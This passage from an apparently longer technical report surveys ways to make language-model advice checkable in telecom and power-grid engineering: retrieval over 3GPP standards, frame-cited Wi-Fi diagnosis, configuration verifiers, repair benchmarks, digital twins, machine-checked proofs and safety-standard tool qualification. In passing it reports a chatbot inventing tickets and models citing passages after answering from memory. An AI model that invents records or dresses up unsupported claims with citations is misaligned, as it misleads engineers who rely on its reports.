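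With the table in its input, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 39% to 93%, and it got 86% of the harder questions right. This is good evidence for giving models documents instead of relying on what they learned in training. It is also a best case, because the researchers supplied the correct table every time. A real system has to find the table first and keep it with its footnotes.

### TelcoAI: splitting standards along their own headings

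*TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system from researchers at Amazon Web Services and the French carrier Bouygues Telecom. The system splits a specification at its headings and keeps subdividing until each section is short enough or has no subsections. It stores the release, series, specification number and version with every passage. A language model writes a description of each table and diagram so that a text search can find them.

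If an engineer asks how certain interfaces in specification 23.558 changed between Releases 17 and 18, TelcoAI splits the question into up to three smaller ones and extracts the specification and release numbers. It searches by meaning and by words, weighted equally (α = 0.5), takes the top 40 passages and discards any from the wrong document or release. It gives the best five of the rest to the model and tells it to name specifications and sections in the answer.

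For the main test, experts wrote 41 questions on 12 specifications. About 60% required one document, 25% required several, and 15% required comparing versions. Every row of the table uses the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 from 2024. "In the answer" is the share of claims in the experts' answers that also appeared in the system's answers. "In the passages" is the share of those same claims that appeared in the passages the search found. Telco-RAG and Chat3GPP are earlier retrieval systems for 3GPP documents.

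| System | In the answer | In the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.42 | – |
| Basic retrieval | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Telco-RAG | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Chat3GPP | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| TelcoAI | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Ghosh and colleagues added TelcoAI's features to basic retrieval one at a time. Splitting text at headings helped most, raising the first score from 0.63 to 0.72. Discarding passages with the wrong metadata added 0.03, and including diagrams added 0.05. The choice of model mattered much less than using TelcoAI. Mistral Large 2 scored 0.22 alone and 0.83 inside TelcoAI, close to Claude's 0.87.

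These are large gains, but the test is small. Only about six of the 41 questions compared versions, and on an easier set of 100 multiple-choice questions TelcoAI scored 93% and Chat3GPP 92%. The main score also doesn't count false claims that an answer adds to the true ones. Ghosh and colleagues report a separate hallucination score of 0.05 for questions that need several documents. None of their scores measures whether the section cited for a claim supports it.

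In every row with retrieval, the answers contain more of the experts' claims than the passages do. The extra claims may come from diagrams or from mistakes by the model that did the marking, but some probably come from Claude's memory. The claims from memory may be correct, but the engineer has no passage to check them against.

### DeepSpecs: following references and revisions

*DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses cross-references and revisions with three databases. The first holds 2,137 specifications split by clause, the second records which lines changed between successive versions, and the third holds 997 change requests, in which 3GPP members explain why they want an amendment.

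DeepSpecs first searches for clauses similar to the question. A program then picks out references such as "see clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214" and fetches those clauses by number. It also follows references in the fetched clauses, up to a set depth. The system then ranks everything it has fetched by relevance to the question. For questions about why a feature changed, it uses the record of changes to find the matching change request.

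The researchers tested how well the systems followed references in ten specifications, counting only references that helped explain the original passage. DeepSpecs found 71% of them and Chat3GPP found 23%. However, only 19% of the clauses DeepSpecs fetched counted as helpful, against 7% for Chat3GPP, so an engineer who opened every clause would read mostly unhelpful ones.

Manvattira and colleagues also collected 573 questions from a telecom forum and a teaching site. A language model compared answers from Chat3GPP and DeepSpecs with answers GPT-4o gave without documents, and chose the better one in each pair. Experts agreed with its choice in 92% of a sample of 144 comparisons. When both systems used GPT-4o to write their answers, Chat3GPP won 62.5% of its comparisons and DeepSpecs won 68.1%. The gap was wider on 350 questions about why a specification had changed, where Chat3GPP won 59.3%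 and DeepSpecs won 77.0%.

In the same experiment, the newer GPT-4.1 won 87.2% of its comparisons on the first set without any documents, far more than GPT-4o with DeepSpecs. DeepSpecs raised GPT-4.1 to 95.4%. This complicates the case for sources, because a better model improved the answers more than retrieval did, although GPT-4.1 also wrote longer answers, which may have helped it. But the comparisons measured which answer was better, not whether an engineer could verify it. Without sources, the reader has to trust GPT-4.1, however good its answers are.

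Retrieval has kept its value with later models. *The Revision Is the Evidence*, from November 2026, tested 39 configurations with four models. Arranging passages as a chain of revisions improved faithfulness to the sources and ratings by experts who did not know which system they were judging. It also worked better than giving a model long stretches of the documents. Most of the gain came from the arrangement, whichever search method found the passages.

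### Answering only from a slice of evidence

TelcoAI and DeepSpecs do not prevent the model from adding information from its training. In *Semantics Over Syntax*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this when they used GPT-4o to extract rules from 5G specifications. The rules concern pairs of fields in the messages that configure a phone. For example, one rule requires two fields to hold the same identifier.

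For each pair of fields, a program gathers evidence: the formal definition of the message, the names of the fields, and sentences around words such as "shall", "must" and "only if", with two lines of context on either side. The program keeps a sentence only if both fields appear in that window. It never identifies a field by an abbreviation alone, because 3GPP abbreviations can have several meanings.

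Under its instructions, the model may use only the slice. It may state a rule only if the text contains mandatory wording, a formula or a table that supports it. It must give a document number, a clause number and a verbatim quotation for each rule. If the text contains no such support, the model must return `NO_RULE`.

Another program then checks the result. The quotation must appear in the slice, each name must match a real field, and the formal definition must allow every value. The rule must also stay within its scope, for instance by covering only fields in the same part of the message. A rule that fails any check becomes `NO_RULE`. The filters also remove conflicting rules and those tied to particular releases. The researchers fix the specification version in advance.

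Huang and colleagues tested the design on 1,482 pairs of fields, varying the evidence. The system produced 57 rules with text from several specifications, nine with only the main specification, and none with only the formal definitions. The last result is encouraging because GPT-4o's training data presumably included plenty of 5G material, yet the system produced no rules when the slice held no supporting sentence.

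The drop from 57 to nine also shows how much a system loses when its store lacks the neighbouring documents. A tool this strict often refuses to give a rule, and it returned `NO_RULE` for 96% of the pairs even with the full evidence. The test counted only the rules the tool produced, so it did not measure how many genuine ones the filters rejected. Even when a quotation matches its source, a reader still has to check that the rule follows from it.

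### Citing a packet instead of a page

A diagnosis needs evidence from the network, but an engineer can check that evidence in much the same way. The model can cite a line in a log, the output of a command, or a numbered packet. A program can also check that the cited item exists. At ShowNet, such a check would have exposed the chatbot's invented tickets.

*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) describes PROBE, a system of this kind built at Cisco. A packet capture is a recording of network traffic, and 802.11 is the technical name for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages. In one capture, the exchange stopped after the second message. A human expert called the capture inconclusive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded from the missing third message that the password was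 wrong.

PROBE first converts the capture into text in which every frame (a unit of Wi-Fi traffic) has a number. Sonnet analyses the text three times, producing three diagnoses each time, and Llama 3.3 70B produces an independent assessment. Each diagnosis must cite frames and indicate whether each frame supports the conclusion. "Insufficient evidence" is an allowed verdict, and the absence of an expected message can support it. Claude Opus 4.1 then compares the best diagnoses with the capture and a human expert's notes, and writes the final version.

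A program calculates the share of cited frames that exist in the recording, so a diagnosis that cites frame 200 of a 53-frame recording loses points. PROBE combines this share with other measures, such as agreement between the diagnoses, into a reliability score. In the tests, neither that score nor the model's own stated confidence reliably predicted which diagnoses were correct. Its stated confidence was exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, whether they were easy or hard.

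Henry and colleagues tested PROBE on 87 captures from company networks, 17 of which two experts had reviewed, making 104 cases. They scored how well the cited frames matched a reference list, with 1 for a perfect match, and counted the decisive frames five times as much as the rest.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Human experts' notes | 0.871 |
| Sonnet, one attempt | 0.912 |
| Sonnet, majority vote | 0.842 |
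| Sonnet once, checked by Opus | 0.964 |
| Full PROBE | 0.957 |

The majority vote did worst because the model tended to be cautious. The vote missed half of the confirmed failures, whereas a single attempt missed 21%. The gain came from a second model checking the diagnoses against the capture. Repeating the analysis did not improve on a single checked attempt. The full system costs about 48 cents and takes 71 seconds per capture.

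The top scores probably overstate the system's performance, because Sonnet and Opus had helped write the reference answers and Opus also saw the expert's notes during the test. Every capture contained a real failure, so the experiment could not measure over-diagnosis.

PROBE's data also include cases in which a model cited real evidence that did not support its conclusion. In one capture, a device requested a website's address over an encrypted connection, got no reply, and then obtained the address in the ordinary way. Sonnet cited real frames but wrongly concluded that the lookup had failed. In six of the 22 failures that Sonnet missed in a single attempt, it listed exactly the right frames but concluded that nothing was wrong.

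Some diagnoses need records from several systems, which may use different identifiers for the same customer or device. *Semantic Network Management* (2026) finds that telecom standards often do not specify how these identifiers correspond. On the larger of its datasets, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every task when the researchers had made the links explicit, but only 78% of tasks when it used the standard interfaces. Even a recent model can therefore fail to connect the evidence when it has access to all of it.

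### When the cited clause is not enough

A search that finds nothing is fairly safe if the system then refuses to answer. The danger is greater when the search finds the general rule but misses the exception, because an engineer who opens the cited clause will find that it is genuine and supports the answer. The low share of cross-references that Chat3GPP found suggests that this could happen often with ordinary retrieval. Following references by number helps, but only where authors number clauses and cite them consistently. Manvattira and colleagues warn that fluent answers with citations can still mislead if the system missed part of the context.

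An outdated document causes a similar problem. The Optus procedure from 2022 was genuine but outdated, as was the source in an Amazon incident described in a later section. Storing the version with each passage lets a program filter out old text, if someone has recorded which version is in force. Keeping that record is easy for 3GPP, which numbers every version, but much harder for a company wiki, where an obsolete page may look the same as a current one.

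A model may also write an answer from memory, then scan the passages for one that fits and cite it, as *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect real reliance on the cited document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) still describes the cited document's influence on the statement as an unverified assumption.

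An advocate of checkable sources can reply that the order does not matter, because if the clause supports the claim, the engineer can rely on the clause however the model arrived at it. That seems right for a single claim. It is less convincing for a whole answer, because a model that looks for passages to fit its conclusion is unlikely to mention one that contradicts it. If it learned from an older release, it may cite the closest wording in the new one and miss the number that changed.

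Some documents are also hard to obtain. DeepSpecs relies on specifications and change requests that anyone can download, but many safety standards must be bought, and some vendors keep manuals behind a customer login. A company can index its licensed copies if the licence allows, but an engineer without access cannot open the cited clause. Format can be an obstacle too. TelcoAI reads Word files, which suits 3GPP, but it does not read scanned PDFs, so many old equipment manuals would be excluded.

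Sometimes the relevant clause of a standard does not answer the question. Dang and colleagues used language models to search 36 procedures in mobile-network specifications for cases the text left open. Two experts accepted 185 of the 197 cases found, and 60 of them made two independent implementations behave differently. In one, a valid message containing an outdated session identifier made one implementation close a single session and the other drop the phone's entire connection. The correct answer to a question about that case is that the standard does not settle it. Models are not yet good at recognising such gaps unaided. When the researchers gave leading models whole specifications without their method, fewer than half of the gaps the models reported were confirmed on inspection.

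### What an engineering citation must contain

An engineering citation has to identify a work, as an academic reference does, and also show that the cited passage applies to the equipment the reader is working with. Each of the six parts below guards against a different mistake.

| Part | What to give | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Publisher, full title and number | The document does not exist |
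| Version | Edition or release of the text | A newer version has replaced it |
| Clause | Clause, table or page, with any footnote | The reader cannot find the passage |
| Quoted passage | Exact words, including conditions | The source does not support the claim |
| Product scope | Models, hardware and software releases covered | The advice is for other equipment |
| Date | Publication date, and when the system fetched the text | A later correction or defect notice is missing |

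A citation for the claim that a Cisco 8000 supports 256 paths would name the *BGP Configuration Guide for Cisco 8000 Series Routers*, the edition of 14 November 2025 and page 190. It would quote the sentence about 256 paths and the table below it, and state that the limit applies from Release 24.4.1 on the listed hardware. An engineer could then see within seconds whether the claim covered their router, whereas with only a page number they would have to find the table themselves.

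A citation to evidence from a live network needs to give the device, its software release, the command or capture, the time, and the exact line or frame. The time is especially important because a router's configuration may have changed since the model read it.

A program can check most of this. It can confirm that the document and clause exist, that the quotation matches word for word, and that the version is current. If it can read the router's model and software release, it can also compare those with the product scope. The engineer still has to judge whether the quoted words support the claim, but only has to read a few lines to do so. Researchers measure this kind of support with citation precision and citation recall.

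## The case for testing advice before it reaches a live system

A complete and accurate citation can still mislead an engineer, because equipment does not always behave as documented. When a router has several routes to the same destination, it chooses one through a fixed series of tie-breaks. RFC 4456, the standard for a BGP feature called route reflection, sets the order of two of these. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, point out that the router software FRRouting reverses that order. A model that quoted the standard word for word would therefore sometimes predict the wrong route. They add that vendors' manuals are incomplete and that behaviour changes even between minor releases, so only the software itself fully determines what a network does.

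People who hold this view care more about whether a fix works than where it came from. They would run it on a copy of the system, or prove that the result has the properties the engineer needs, whether the model cited a manual, a forum post or nothing. IETF's *NetConfBench* (2026), a draft benchmark for configuration agents, follows the same principle. It mainly measures whether the configured network passes functional tests, and its scores for commands and reasoning serve only as diagnostic aids. Testing can also answer questions that a standard leaves open, since an engineer can watch what a particular implementation does.

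### One routing change, from syntax check to rollback

Suppose a telephone company's Cisco 8000 router has two external BGP connections that lead to an emergency call centre, but uses only one. A language model proposes a change that should make the router use both. The proposal contains two mistakes, and the change would also expose two faults in the equipment.

The stage that takes the least effort is a syntax check, in which a program compares each line with the grammar of the router's configuration language. The model generated `maximum-paths 2`, without the `ebgp` that Cisco's guide puts before the number, so the check rejects the line. It would also reject an invented command, but it cannot show where traffic will go.

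A configuration verifier can. Batfish, a widely used open-source verifier, translates each router's configuration into a common form. It then simulates the messages the routers would exchange until their routes stop changing, and works out where each router would forward each packet. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, use the result to check four kinds of property:

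- Reachability(*r*, *p*): packets that start at router *r* arrive at the addresses *p*.
- Isolation(*r*, *p*): no packet that starts at *r* ever gets to *p*.
- Waypointing(*r*, *p*, *w*): on the way from *r* to *p*, every packet crosses router *w*.
- LoadBalancing(*r*, *p*, *n*): packets on the way from *r* to *p* divide over *n* paths.

The model also wrote a new filter for the second connection that leaves out the call centre's addresses. Every line is valid. Reachability still holds because the first connection works, but LoadBalancing with *n* = 2 fails. The verifier therefore exposes the mistake only if somebody uses it to check load balancing.

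A network emulator runs the vendors' own router software on ordinary servers and connects the copies with virtual links, so it can catch errors in the software as well as in the configuration. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a software error in Google's network, where one vendor's routers sent an unusual but valid BGP message that crashed the routing process on another vendor's routers. If the change in the example triggered the same bug, an emulator running both vendors' software could reveal it, while a verifier with one idealised model of BGP would miss it.

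Some faults appear only on real equipment. Krentsel and colleagues also saw a hardware fault that left a router missing forwarding entries, and an emulator would not reproduce it. Operators can limit the damage with a staged rollout, changing one router or site and measuring the effect before they continue. If something breaks, they restore the previous configuration (a rollback). Cisco's IOS XR command `commit confirmed` undoes a change automatically unless the engineer confirms it within a set time.

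Rollback cannot bring back the calls that failed in the meantime, and it shortens an outage only if somebody notices the problem.

### Choosing between a verifier and an emulator

A verifier depends on a handwritten model of router behaviour, which is often incomplete. In 2025, Krentsel and colleagues gave the verifier Batfish 1,500 configurations from working routers. Batfish failed to parse any of them because they all used features it did not support. In a survey of 30 network engineers, 74% of those who knew of verification tools named missing features or protocols among the biggest barriers to using them.

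Batfish can also be wrong about a configuration that it does read. Krentsel and colleagues connected three routers in a row, and Batfish reported that the middle one could not reach the first. Arista's real router software connected all three. Batfish had ignored an address because the line that set it came before the line `no switchport`, an order that Arista's software accepts. This error was a false alarm, but a similar gap could hide a real fault. (Safety standards deal with unreliable checking tools through tool qualification, which the next section covers.)

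Emulation doesn't need a hand-written model, and it now takes little enough computing power to use on large networks. Krentsel and colleagues ran a copy of a 30-router part of Google's network, with routers from several vendors. The copy took 12 to 17 minutes to start. After they loaded the configurations and millions of recorded routes, it took about three minutes to settle on its routes. *REAL* (2026) describes an emulator that handles a 1,000-node network four times faster than the best simulators and can run 4,500 nodes on four ordinary servers.

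But each run of an emulator covers only one situation. A network with 200 links can lose two of them in 19,900 ways. At three minutes a run, testing every pair one after another would take about six weeks, and testing every set of three would take more than seven years. Running many copies in parallel helps, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the network. A symbolic verifier treats the state of each link as an unknown and checks all the combinations together.

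Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever try to get both advantages by having an AI agent keep the verifier's model up to date. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, adds a routing feature to the verifier's code. Another program compares the verifier's predictions with a trusted reference, and every disagreement goes back to the agent. The reference was Batfish for two features and emulated routers for a third. A second agent reads the new code and writes harder test cases.

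Every run ended with full agreement on 544 to 648 test cases and cost $19 to $42. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever acknowledge that this agreement is weaker than a proof, because the second agent may run out of new cases to try before it has found every error. They reply that hand-written verifiers also lack proofs.

### Cornetto: 231 broken networks

Protogeros and colleagues also built Cornetto, a benchmark that uses Batfish to grade repairs by language models. They generate a working configuration for a real network layout, then break it with faults from a library of 27 types, such as a wrong subnet mask, two swapped filters or a rule that blocks all traffic on an interface. They use each fault alone and in 50 combinations of two to eight faults. Applying these 77 sets to a small, a medium and a large network gives 231 scenarios.

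The networks have from 20 to 754 routers and an average of 16,100 lines of configuration. On average the faults change only 0.44% of the lines, so finding them is a large part of the task. The model receives the network's layout, its configuration files and a list of failed properties. It must name the faulty routers, explain the cause and supply edits, each consisting of the text to find and its replacement.

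Batfish then calculates how the repaired network would forward traffic. Let *F* be the number of failed properties that the repair restores, *U* the number it leaves broken, and *R* the number of regressions, meaning properties that held before the repair and fail after it. Then

fix score = *F* / (*F* + *U* + *R*)

regression rate = *R* / (*F* + *U* + *R*).

If a fault broke ten properties and the repair restored eight but broke two others, the fix score would be 8/12, or 67%, and the regression rate 2/12, or 17%. A repair is strictly correct only if it restores every broken property without breaking any others.

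| Model | Released | Fix score | Regression rate | Strictly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
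| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 4.5% | 4.9% | about 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 1.7% | 2.0% | about 1% |

(The paper prints the last two success rates as 0.03 and 0.01. They must be fractions, since a single scenario is 0.43% of the total.)

The best model repaired 59 of the 231 networks completely. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired almost as many and had less than half of GPT-5.2's regression rate, although its fix score was much lower. An operator whose network mostly works would probably prefer Claude's results. GPT-OSS-20B's low regression rate does not make it a good choice, because it fixed almost nothing.

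Scores fell as the input got longer, and larger networks produce longer input. Even so, the leading models almost always did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the files that contained faults, although the shorter input narrowed down where the faults were. A faulty line can often be understood only by comparing it with the settings of the router at the other end of the link.

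When models chose their own files, GPT-5 mini picked out 83% of the faulty routers and its fix score rose by 5.7 points, while Gemini 3 Flash picked out 68% and its score fell by 4.7 points. When a network had several faults, models tended to stop after finding some of them.

Cornetto has limits as a guide to real networks. Its configurations are synthetic, and it checks each network in only one state, without testing the effect of link failures. Protogeros and colleagues left those out because the models already struggled without them. Every scenario also contains a fault, so the benchmark cannot measure over-diagnosis. A later section covers that problem and another benchmark, FaulT-Bench. Newer models have superseded all the leading ones in the table, so the 25.5% figure dates from the end of 2025 and may be well below what current models can do.

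### Returning the errors to the model

Cornetto allowed one attempt per network, plus a retry if the software could not read the answer. Engineers rarely limit themselves to one attempt, and an agent doesn't have to either. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a typical loop, in which the model proposes a configuration and a verifier builds the network, applies the proposal and runs its checks. The verifier then returns a pass or a fail, with a report on interfaces, connections between routers and reachability.

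The agent turns each failure into an instruction for the next attempt. For example, if two routers have not formed a connection, the next prompt defines them as neighbours and lists the settings they need. The software rebuilds the network after a failed attempt so that old errors do not carry over, and the loop ends when a proposal passes.

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, tried this on Cornetto's 231 scenarios. Their agents could open files, edit a working copy, call Batfish and roll back every edit since the last successful check, all within 30 steps. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

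| Setup | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Agent without a verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Agent with a verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Agent with a verifier, given all the files at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

The verifier cut regressions by more than two-thirds but also lowered the fix score. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the model more cautious about editing. With a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, the fix score rose from 18.6% to 20.0% and the regression rate fell from 5.6% to 2.9%.

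The low regression rates are partly a product of the test. During the repair, Batfish checked the same list of properties that decided the final score, so an agent could see how it would score before submitting its work. Few operators have a complete list of what their network should do. The fix scores support the method less strongly, since GPT-5 mini left about half of the damage unrepaired even with this feedback. On average, the agents called the verifier only two or three times per task.

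Stronger models may make better use of the errors they get back. In work by Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, agents using Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 extended a verifier, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to add any of the three features. But that task differed from repair, and Asadli and colleagues did not test any of the leading models of late 2026.

### A digital twin for the control room

Grid operators cannot try out advice on a live power system, but they can calculate how electricity would flow. In a common approximation, the power on a line between points *i* and *j* is

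(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) / *x*,

where *θ* is the phase angle of the voltage at each point and *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. A simulator finds the angles at which the power entering and leaving every point balances. It then compares the flow on each line with the most that the line can carry.

Suppose two identical lines each bring 300 megawatts into a city and can each safely carry 500. A language model suggests switching one off for repairs. If no other line can take the load, the simulator will show 600 megawatts on the remaining line, and the advice is dangerous whatever procedure the model cites.

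In *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory proposed building such a check into a control-room assistant. The assistant would connect a language model to a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real grid through live measurements. When an operator asks a question, the model drafts recommendations, and the twin simulates each one before the operator sees any of them. The operator can add complications, such as a failure of communications equipment, and run the simulation again. The software then discards any recommendation that would cause serious disruption and shows the operator the rest.

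The operator then makes the decision because, according to Choi and colleagues, eGridGPT has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

The report proposed this design but did not test any control-room advice. Its one result concerned a preparatory job, matching equipment names between the grid's live model and its planning model. The names often differ, and staff usually need weeks to match them. A language model produced matches within a minute, and a simulation based on them closely followed one based on the live model. This is useful, but if a language model helps to build the twin, a wrong match could let bad advice pass the test on the twin.

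The laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), is still pursuing the idea. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* lists a fully automated digital twin joined to eGridGPT as the next step. According to NLR's page *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* (its term for AI), updated in October 2026, its researchers are developing agents that set up grid studies, run the simulations and check the results. Human experts still review the assumptions and approve decisions. Faster statistical models screen large numbers of scenarios, but detailed simulation remains part of validation.

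### Proofs that a machine can check

A test covers only the cases somebody runs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every case. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof checking suits language models unusually well. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

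Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to write machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. They started with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. They turned each test into a formal statement that the program will finish normally on every permitted input, and Claude had to prove that statement.

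The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs of up to 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The checker can review a proof of that length, which no engineer could do by hand. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

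Engineers can check this output directly, so it needs no citation to be convincing. If they want to know whether a library can crash on a malformed file, such a proof is better evidence than a manual.

### Checking the wrong property

A proof shows only what its statement covers. A decompression library could be proved never to crash and still always return the wrong data. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the library example supports it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

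During the Optus outage, a test with ordinary calls would have passed because they still had another route, even though most emergency calls were failing. An emulator would have helped only if it included the emergency-call system and someone had placed an emergency call in it.

Some tools cannot check the relevant property. *Astragalus* (2026), a system that repairs configurations with the help of a simulator, handles only routing protocols, so it cannot repair the rules that translate addresses or steer particular kinds of traffic. Errors in those rules can also cause outages. Its test suite also misses some routing faults. For example, if the command to announce a route is missing, the route never appears in the simulation, so no test can examine it.

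Software can derive the list of properties from a configuration that already works. Cornetto does this safely because its starting configurations are correct by design. On a real network, the software would record any existing mistake as a requirement and then count the repair as a regression. A language model could write the list instead, but it may make the same mistake about the network in both the fix and the test.

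### Advice that nobody can try out

If a fitter tightens a bolt to the torque a model gave and the bolt holds, that does not show the torque was right. Too much torque can weaken a bolt without breaking it immediately, and too little can let it work loose after months of vibration. A manufacturer can test hundreds of bolts to destruction and publish a limit, but the fitter has only one bolt, so the only practical check is to look up the torque in the right edition of the manual for that part.

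No experiment can settle the meaning of a regulation. An engineer can test whether emergency calls connect, but whether a carrier must report a particular fault depends on the wording of the rule and on how the regulator and the courts read it. Testing can also only partly guide the decision to evacuate a plant. A simulation can estimate how far a gas leak would spread, if there is time to run one. But the concentration at which people must leave comes from the site's emergency plan, and nobody can safely stay behind to check whether that limit is too cautious.

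Tests often rely on a number from a document. The plan to switch off a line failed the grid simulation because 600 megawatts exceeds the line rating of 500. If a language model had given that rating from memory as 700, the plan would have passed. The simulator's physics would still have been correct, so only checking the rating against its source document would have exposed the error.

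## The case for applying safety-engineering standards

A safety engineer would object to that plan before anyone ran the simulation, because nobody had established how often the model misquotes line ratings or who would notice. On this view, a tool whose errors can reach a safety function must meet the same standards as other safety tools before anyone uses it. A safety function keeps a hazard from hurting people, as a relay does when it disconnects an overloaded power line. Functional safety is the discipline of making sure such functions work when needed.

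Safety engineers accept abstention, citations and tests as evidence. Unlike the advocates of those methods, they require the company that wants to use the tool to collect this evidence for one defined use, before anybody relies on the tool.

### What the security agencies advise

Government agencies take this view in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as power grids and water plants. The agencies warn that AI can hallucinate and give operators false information. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should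 not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

That sentence is about making decisions, whereas a reference tool informs the person who makes them. The agencies accept that language models can help infrastructure companies with decisions and maintenance schedules. They say companies typically use these models in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and use simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. The agencies therefore don't rule out a chatbot that advises a control room, but they warn that giving decision-makers false information can lead to unsafe conditions and damaged equipment.

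"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write. If an AI system only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through the company's existing process for approving changes. The agencies are warier of systems that act on equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it, and they want companies to limit such control unless a human is in the loop. They also want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or a second sensor, and to keep the skills they need to run the plant without it. A later section covers the evidence on how well people do this kind of checking.

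The agencies recommend that operators set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant reverts to systems without AI. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should try a new system on test equipment, then on realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then in production. The agencies also prefer that a plant push data out to the AI instead of giving it a standing connection into the control network. An agent like ShowNet's, which logs in to devices to run commands, would not fit that design.

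The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a sufficient number of tests. The agencies observe that international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. Engineers have to go to older standards for a method of deciding how much evidence a tool needs.

### How safety standards classify tools

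IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, and many industries have their own versions of it. El-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, explains how it sorts the tools that engineers use to develop safety software:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the code or data of the safety system. A text editor is an example.
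- T2 tools test or verify the design or the code. An error can hide a defect but cannot create one. An example is a program that scans code for mistakes.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the running code, as a compiler does when it translates a programmer's text into machine instructions.

Tool qualification is the evidence a safety standard requires before anyone may rely on a tool's output. For every T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. A developer can check a compiler against the definition of its programming language, but no specification gives the right answer to every question an engineer might ask a language model.

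The verifier Batfish would be in class T2, since it can miss a bad configuration but cannot create one. Engineers who rely on it to catch a language model's mistakes therefore need evidence about Batfish as well.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, combines a tool's impact with the chance of detecting its errors. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could not introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to reveal one, and TI2 if it could. Tool error detection is TD1 if engineers have high confidence that they would prevent or catch the error, TD2 if their confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. Together these give a tool confidence level:

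| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name is confusing, because a higher level means that the tool needs more evidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

Aviation uses the standard DO-330, which has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5 (Validas, *What Is Tool Classification?*). TQL-1 applies when a tool's output becomes part of airborne software whose failure could be catastrophic. A tool that can only overlook errors normally needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers rely on it to skip other checks on the most critical software. A tool needs qualification only when a team uses it to replace or automate a required step and does not verify its output.

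In both cars and aircraft, a good check on a tool's output can reduce or remove the need for evidence about the tool itself. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, as El-Sayed described it in 2024, would make this trade-off explicit by setting four levels of required confidence. For a tool that generates part of the most critical safety functions, the required level is 1 if engineers can detect errors directly in the tool's input or output, 3 if they can detect them only in data derived from it, and 4 if they can't detect them either way.

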